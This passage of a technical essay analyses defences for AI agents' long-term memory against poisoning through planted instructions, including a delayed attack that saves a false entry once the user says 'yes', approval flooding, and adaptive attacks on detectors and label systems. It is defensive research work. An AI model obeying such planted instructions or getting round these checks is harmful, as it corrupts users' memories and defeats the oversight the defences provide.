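These numbers are small compared with the "dozens or hundreds" of decisions a day that Anthropic says its coding agent's prompts require. With a dialog before every write, the lighter user would see 50 dialogs in about 19 days, and the heavy user in under three days. With dialogs only when outside text is present, the lighter user would take about three months to see 50. Breaks of a day or more between dialogs should help attention recover, although the field experiment by Vance and colleagues suggests that some habituation would still build up.

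Exempting explicit requests from confirmation eliminates almost no dialogs because such requests are rare. It also requires the program to recognise a real request, which the delayed attack makes difficult. Showing the dialog only in conversations that contain outside text eliminates far more dialogs. This also covers the delayed attack, as long as the program keeps requiring confirmation after the turn in which the document arrived.

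An attacker could try to wear the user down by making the agent request one save after another. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, flooding an approver with requests always succeeded when there was no limit, and succeeded 45–60% of the time when the program limited their number. Memory entries are seldom urgent, so a program could use a stricter rule, such as discarding all further save requests in a conversation after the user refuses one.

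Too many prompts also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

### Notices and undo

A notice after the write avoids interrupting the user. It suits memory better than many other actions because a program can delete an entry before the agent uses it, whereas nobody can recall an email that has reached a stranger. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether the user can reverse an action. For memory, the answer changes over time, because deleting an entry fully reverses the write only if the entry hasn't yet affected anything.

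Gemini's notice in Rehberger's test linked to a page of saved entries, so the user had to follow the link to see what had changed. A better notice would show the entry itself, its source if known, and an Undo button. In the delayed attack, the notice is badly timed because it arrives with the answer the user was waiting for and will read first.

The program could allow for this by keeping a new entry out of retrieval until the user has had a reasonable chance to respond. A one-day wait would matter little for a favourite food but would be annoying for a fact the user needs in the next conversation. If outside text was in the context when the entry was written and the user never looks at the notice, the entry should expire. Otherwise, the attacker could succeed without a "yes", because silence would count as approval.

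Undo must also remove any later entries that repeat the false one, like those in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. A program can delete them together if it records which entry each one was derived from. Undo can't reverse an email the agent has sent or a decision the user has made, so a dialog before the write is safer for entries that could lead to such actions.

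## Detecting planted instructions and restricting what they can write

A confirmation dialog before each memory write protects only users who read it. Developers can also run a detector that looks for planted instructions in incoming text, or restrict the agent so that outside text can't cause a write, however the attacker words it.

### Recognising the instruction

The planted instruction in the delayed attack is recognisable because it specifies a reply to wait for and something to save. Dash and colleagues therefore class conditional commands as strong-signal attacks, whose raw text contains patterns a classifier could find. This group also includes immediate commands, as well as claims that the attacker repeats until the agent saves them. Weak-signal attacks, such as a false policy in a manual, look like ordinary information.

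They tested four detectors that other researchers had built for ordinary prompt injection. They then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning.

| Detector | Strong-signal attacks caught | False alarms on benign inputs | Caught after retraining | False alarms after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 1.00% | 74.45% | 2.67% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 45.00% | 72.78% | 8.67% |
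| PIGuard | 51.67% | 0.33% | 48.33% | 5.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 53.33% | Not reported | Not reported |

PromptArmor, which asks a large language model to look for injections, did best overall. PIGuard, a much smaller classifier, raised fewer false alarms but missed almost half of the attacks. The other two detectors flagged about half of the harmless inputs, so they would be unusable in an everyday assistant without changes.

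Retraining did not consistently improve the defenses. PromptArmor and PIGuard caught fewer strong-signal attacks afterwards and raised more false alarms, although PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks rose from 18.34% to 46.66%. CommandSans's false alarms fell by four-fifths, so Dash and colleagues understate its result when they conclude that retraining brought no meaningful improvement.

These rates cover the whole strong-signal group, and Dash and colleagues give no separate figure for conditional commands. A detector trained on ordinary injections may be better at recognising commands to act immediately than commands to act after the user says "yes".

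The delay also affects when the detector should run. If it checks only the newest message, it checks the document in the first turn and a harmless "yes" in the second, so an instruction missed in the first turn is never checked again. Checking the whole context again when the agent requests a memory write would give the detector another chance to catch the instruction.

Detection also depends heavily on tone. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested PromptArmor's method with GPT-5.4-mini on emails meant to poison an agent's memory. It caught 85% of the emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. DataFilter caught none of either kind. None of the emails contained a condition about the user's reply. A conditional command has to specify an action, so it probably resembles an order more than a statement. But an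 attacker who can get a false statement into memory through an inferred write doesn't need the condition.

### What an alarm means

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but it matters how rare poisoned documents are. Let p be the share of documents that contain a planted instruction, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless documents that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is:

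p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

PromptArmor has a detection rate of d = 0.8444 and a false positive rate of f = 0.01. If 1 document in 10,000 is poisoned, it would raise an average of 0.84 real alarms and about 100 false ones per 10,000 documents, so only about 0.8% of its alarms would be real. About 1.5% of PIGuard's alarms would be real, but it would miss far more attacks.

The 1-in-10,000 figure is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If 1 document in 100 were poisoned, as might happen in a mailbox under attack, about 46% of PromptArmor's alarms would be real.

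The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. MPBench has 2,997 benign examples, but several of the published rates are impossible with a sample of that size, and all of them are possible with a sample of 300. If the sample was 300, PromptArmor's 1.00% means three false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. In the 1-in-10,000 example, about 4% of alarms would be real at the lower rate and about 0.3% at the higher rate.

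A detector can still be useful at these rates if a false alarm causes little disruption. Someone who gives an assistant 20 documents a day would see a false alarm about every five days. They would be irritated if the assistant refused to open the document, but often wouldn't notice if it paused memory writes for that conversation. The detector still misses about 16% of strong-signal attacks.

### Following text from its source

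A program that tracks provenance marks text as untrusted when it enters the context, carries the mark into anything the model derives from it, and refuses or escalates a write that depends on marked text. The program doesn't need to recognise an attack to do this. The general method, information-flow control, is decades older than language models.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define two integrity labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. When the model produces something from several inputs, the program combines their labels with an operation called a join, which they write as ⊔. For integrity, a single untrusted input is enough to make the result untrusted:

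T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U

A consequential tool call may run only if the decision to make it and all its arguments have the label T. Treating the memory tool as consequential, the rule applies to the Einstein conversation as follows:

1. The user's request for a summary is T, and the document is U.
2. The model reads both, so its reply is T ⊔ U = U. The copy of the planted instruction in the reply therefore keeps the mark, even though it is now in the assistant's own message.
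3. The user's "yes" is T. The model reads it together with the earlier conversation, so anything it produces next is U ⊔ T = U.
4. The model requests a memory write. The request is U, and the program refuses it.

A trusted reply can't lower the label of a conversation that already contains untrusted text. Gemini's same-turn restriction lacked this protection. The program also doesn't have to decide what the "yes" meant.

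Everything the model produces after reading the document becomes untrusted, including its response to a genuine request. Labelling individual values can avoid this, but only if the program knows each value's source. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can be lost because models paraphrase and combine their inputs. Treating all derived text as untrusted is safer but could prevent much of an agent's useful work.

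### Three rules for the same conversation

The table compares a same-turn block, a block for the rest of the conversation, and tracking where each value came from. The user makes both legitimate requests in a conversation where the agent has read an outside document.

| Rule | The Einstein attack | "Remember the date in this letter" | "Remember that I'm a vegetarian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-turn block | Succeeds after "yes" | Blocked if the letter arrives with the request, allowed one turn later | Allowed one turn after the document |
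| Block for the rest of the conversation | Stopped | Blocked | Blocked |
| Tracking each value's source | Stopped, if the labels are right | Needs the user's approval of the date | Allowed |

The same-turn block interferes least with legitimate requests, but it doesn't stop the attack. It even refuses a write that the user clearly requests in one message, while allowing one that follows a vague "yes" in the next.

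Blocking memory for the rest of the conversation stops the attack without any judgement about sources. But the user can't save the date from the letter or an unrelated dietary preference. They can save the preference in a new conversation, but would have to type the date there.

Tracking the source of each value can separate these cases because the decision to save and the content of the entry get separate labels. For the dietary preference, both come from the user. For the letter, the decision comes from the user but the date comes from outside, so the program can show the date and ask for approval. In the attack, both come from the document, so the program can refuse without asking the user.

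*AgentKernel* (2026) describes the same choice as whether to label whole sessions or individual memory items. It finds session labels sound but impractical for interactive agents. Item labels are more usable, but hostile text may obscure where a passage came from, so an item may get a more trusted label than it should. AgentKernel accepts this risk and uses a separate list of permitted actions as a backstop.

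A memory feature could combine the two by using a label for the whole conversation to decide whether a write needs a dialog, and labels for individual values to decide what the dialog names as the source. A mistake about one value would then make the source line misleading, but would not let the write happen without a dialog. The downside is that the vegetarian would see a dialog too, which seems acceptable given how rarely assistants save memories.

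### How CaMeL and FIDES enforce such rules

Tracking individual values only works if the model that chooses the tools hasn't read the untrusted text. Otherwise, that text could have influenced every decision the model makes. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, solve this with a pattern called Dual LLM. A planning model sees the user's request and chooses the tools. Untrusted results go into variables, and the planner sees only the variables' names. A quarantined model with no tools can read the variables and extract or summarise their contents.

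FIDES is the system that Costa and colleagues built. For a request to remember the date in a letter, it could work like this:

1. The planner calls a tool to read the letter. The program stores the text in a variable with the label U.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model for the date. The answer goes into a second variable, also U.
3. The planner calls the memory tool with the second variable as the entry. The decision is T because the planner has read only the user's message, and the entry is U.

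The strict rule for consequential calls would refuse this write because one argument is untrusted. FIDES can also consider a value's type. For example, a policy could accept a yes-or-no answer where it would reject free text, because one bit of information is too little for an instruction. A developer could perhaps extend this to dates. The letter could still contain a false date, but that field couldn't hold a rule for the agent.

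In the Einstein conversation, the planner would never receive the planted instruction. It also wouldn't receive the question that the user's "yes" answers, because that question is part of the hidden summary. The planner could pass the reply and the summary to the quarantined model, which would write more about Einstein and have no memory tool. No published test appears to cover this kind of exchange, and separating the two models this way could easily make an assistant clumsier in conversation.

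FIDES can also let the planner read a variable in full, but it then treats the conversation as untrusted. CaMeL is stricter because its plan can't depend on what the tools return, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). CaMeL could summarise an email, but its design doesn't suit a request to carry out whatever tasks an email contains.

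Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and compared it with a basic agent. The last four columns show the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic | On | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
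| FIDES | Off | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers checked by hand and judged harmless or wrongly scored. With policy checks on, both agents stopped every attack, so hiding text in variables mainly restores some of the usefulness lost to the checks. FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 42% for the basic agent with checks and 84% for the basic agent without them. With the o1 reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, and newer ones may handle variables better.

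The perfect security result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labeled as untrusted every data field that an AgentDojo attack uses. A developer of a real product couldn't do this, because nobody has a list of all future attacks. The safest substitute is to label all outside data as untrusted, which makes the agent even less useful.

Published results on CaMeL's usefulness are mixed. Kolluri and colleagues, citing the original papers on both systems, report that task completion on AgentDojo fell by up to 30%. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CaMeL configurations tested in a later benchmark, AgentDyn, completed no tasks. This result is probably weak evidence about simple requests, because AgentDyn's tasks change as the agent works and CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the agent finds.

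Kolluri and colleagues also point out that the usual comparison is unfair because it gives a defended agent no human help but treats every action of an undefended agent as approved. They built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. Without any human approval, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES on AgentDojo. It also reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

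None of these results shows how the systems handle writes to long-term memory. AgentDojo tests attacks within a single session, so it doesn't cover an attack that saves something now and causes harm in a later session. Judging by their designs, both systems should stop the delayed write if the developer treats the memory tool as consequential.

### When the user approves an exception

The letter shows why these systems need exceptions, but an exception that covers too much can undo the protection. When a call breaks a policy, the original FIDES blocks it and notifies the planner, which can try something else. CaMeL includes a user confirmation step. Prudentia offers two kinds of approval that affect the labels very differently.

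If the user approves a single call, that call runs but the conversation stays untrusted, so the next such call needs another approval. If the user instead endorses the data, Prudentia relabels it from untrusted (U) to trusted (T), and the planner can read it and act on it without asking again. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email with ten tasks would need either one endorsement or ten separate approvals.

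Endorsement would be dangerous in the delayed attack. Suppose the program asks the user whether to trust the Einstein document so that the planner can read it, and the user agrees because it looks like an ordinary biography. The planted instruction is then trusted too, and when the user later says "yes", the memory write passes the policy check, just as it passed Gemini's restriction. Kolluri and colleagues count approvals only in harmless runs and assume the user would grant them, so their figures measure how much work endorsement saves but not how often people would endorse a hostile document.

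They decided against a similar blanket approval for releasing private data because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation. The same argument seems to apply to memory. A user can reasonably trust a document's account of Einstein's life without trusting the document to determine what the assistant remembers.

### Labels and quarantine in the memory store

Labels can protect later sessions only if the program saves them along with the memory entry. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a test case in which an agent saves a financial forecast in one session and puts it in a report in another. FIDES could not connect the report to the original source because its record of sources had ended with the first session. The gap is more in the implementation than in the theory, since the formal model by Costa and colleagues does assign labels to data that tools write.

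*MemLineage* (2026) does this by attaching the label to the memory entry, and suggests running FIDES on top. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a fuller record, with a digital signature, an expiry date, and a chain that links each entry to the user's intent, the planning step and the tool call that produced it. If the chain is broken, or an administrator later flags the session as compromised, the program can quarantine the entry. In the Einstein case, the chain would lead back to a request for a summary, which doesn't justify saving the user's age.

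PerMIT, from Jiang and colleagues, quarantines outside content by default. It trusts only what the user typed and exact values that someone has confirmed at a gate. Other entries can be stored, but when the agent recalls one, it receives a reference instead of the text. A separate model without tools can search the quarantined entries. To read one or pass it to a sensitive tool, the agent must go through the gate, which shows the exact value, the user's original instruction and the source.

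Under this design, if the user types "yes" in the chat, the system treats only that word as trusted. The agent might still save the false age, but the entry would stay in quarantine because the user didn't type the age.

Jiang and colleagues prove two properties and checked the main proofs with Lean 4, a program for verifying mathematics. The first is that every argument to a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value the user confirmed for that tool. The second concerns any two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that have the same starting state, user inputs and random choices, but may contain different hidden text:

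DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

DT is the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the reviewer decided, and Beh is everything the agent did. If two runs have the same displays and decisions, the agent behaves the same way in both. Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate displays.

The proofs don't cover whether the reviewer decides correctly. Once someone has confirmed a value for a tool, the agent can also reuse it with that tool at any time and for any purpose. For example, if someone confirmed a harmless-looking email address for one message, the agent could use it for the next without asking again.

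The researchers tested PerMIT on *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), the benchmark version of Piet and colleagues' attack, which leaks private data through email. The table shows attack success, followed by a usefulness score from 0 to 100. The first three rows are for a common type of memory that searches stored text.

| Defence | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, score 82 | 10%, score 67 | 80%, score 54 | 20%, score 99 |
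| A-MemGuard | 0%, score 34 | 15%, score 69 | 70%, score 51 | 25%, score 83 |
| LLM-Auditor | 0%, score 53 | 5%, score 64 | 0%, score 55 | 0%, score 91 |
| PerMIT, gate accepts everything | 0%, score 96 | 10%, score 91 | 10%, score 90 | 0%, score 86 |
| PerMIT, the agent's model checks | 0%, score 90 | 0%, score 87 | 0%, score 89 | 0%, score 79 |

PerMIT's zero attack success rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 is weaker evidence that the defence works, because that model resisted the attack without any defence. The result for Kimi K2.5 is more informative. Attack success fell from 80% to 10% even when the gate accepted everything, so most of the reduction came from the separation itself. PerMIT also searches memory differently, which may explain some of its higher usefulness scores.

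All the success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 cases per result, the number Piet and colleagues used. With 20 cases, a true success rate of almost 14% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. The tests also began with the poisoned entry already in memory, so they measured whether PerMIT limits the effects of a bad entry. A delayed command would matter earlier, when the agent decides to write the entry.

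### Write policies and screening

A developer can also limit what memory may contain. Dash and colleagues recommend precise policies on what the agent may store instead of vague ones about saving important information. OpenClaw's tendency not to save things didn't help much against conditional commands, so a policy for this attack should restrict both what is saved and where it comes from, and the program should enforce it. For example, a rule that memory never holds permissions or security exemptions would exclude the false two-factor exemption even if the user really did say "yes".

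Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes an open-source tool that sits between an agent and its memory and checks every read and write with detectors and a written policy.

Torres and colleagues built such a defence, AM-Sentry. It has three write policies of increasing strictness and an optional screen that checks entries again when the agent retrieves them. They tested it on five memory systems with four models, using emails and calendar invitations that carried false information or instructions. Without a defence, about 98% of the attacks reached memory and about 60% changed what the agent did later.

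The loosest policy asks a language model whether an entry would be useful, which stops very little. The middle policy has the model score each entry from 0 to 1 on four qualities, and the program then calculates:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The program saves an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0, and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction from such an email therefore has a vulnerability of 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the program rejects it. A plain fact has a type score of 0, so its vulnerability is 0 whatever its source. If the model classed the false two-factor exemption as a fact about the user, only the usefulness score could keep it out.

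The origin score is especially unreliable against the delayed attack. A statement by the user scores 1.0, which also makes the vulnerability 0. A model that mistakes the "yes" for the user's approval could easily give the attacker's entry that score. The program should therefore take the origin from its own records, not from a model's judgment.

The strictest policy uses seven scores, rejects an entry outright if it could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way, and has a second model check whether an injection has misled the first. It reduced the share of attacks that reached memory to 15% on average with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77% got through with the small Llama 3.1 8B model. After Torres and colleagues added the retrieval screen, the average success rate of the whole attack was below 12% for the three larger models and 20% for Llama.

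The defense made the agent's answers only slightly less accurate in tests by Torres and colleagues. On one of the memory systems, a 0-to-1 score for how closely the answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 for most models. They say the strictest version almost completely blocks the attack on most models, which seems generous if roughly one attack in nine may still work. They chose the weights in the formulas by intuition, tested a simulated working week, and did not include commands that wait for a reply.

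### Attacks that adapt to the defence

AM-Sentry's results also come from tests in which the attackers didn't know it was there, as Torres and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who knows how a defence works can design attacks to evade it, which can make the defence much less effective.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) tested a defence that keeps its own record of what the user wants and has a model judge the agent's actions against that record. An untrained version stopped every attack at first, but only by rejecting almost everything, and it completed none of the harmless tasks. A perfect score against a fixed set of attacks therefore doesn't show that a defence can recognise them. Attacks aimed at the judge then succeeded 12.5% of the time, attacks aimed at the record 25.0%, and attacks aimed at both 37.5%.

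A-MemGuard compares the lines of reasoning that different memories lead to and flags any that disagrees with the rest as suspicious. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), this fails when an attacker adds so many consistent false entries that the true ones become the exception. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, A-MemGuard hardly helped even when the attacker had not added that many.

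Instructions to the model worked better in some cases. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated process to improve the warnings in an assistant's system prompt, and also tried marking external text so the model could recognise it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, the improved warnings reduced memory writes to almost zero, even against an adaptive attack. The same warnings were much less reliable on other models, so a developer who changes models would need to retest the defence.

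An attacker can't get past FIDES or PerMIT just by rewording an instruction, because both systems' rules depend on where text came from. The attacker can still target the labels, or the person or model that approves exceptions. Jiang and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested PerMIT against hostile entries optimised to fool the approving model. That test matters because their proofs leave all the remaining risk with that model's decision.

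Neither system protects users if the text deceives them. Costa and colleagues note that a hostile email can still make the quarantined model produce a false summary. If the user believes the summary and asks the agent to remember the false claim, the program will treat the claim as trusted because it came from the user.

### Review and deletion

Some false entries will get through, so the store also needs a way to recover. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* observes that current defences typically check an entry only when the agent writes it. It recommends database safeguards such as version history, expiry dates and rollback to an earlier state.

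Recording the source of each memory entry makes a later review much more effective. Suppose a company learns in March that a document its employees summarised in January contained a planted instruction. It can use the records to find and quarantine every entry that came from that document, including those that look true, instead of having someone read each user's memories and guess. A better detector could also recheck old sources and catch an instruction that the January version missed.

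Rolling the store back to its state before the document arrived would also remove everything the user has legitimately saved since. Removing only the document's entries and those derived from them avoids this. Even then, according to the same paper, no method yet guarantees that deleting an entry from a knowledge base removes its influence.
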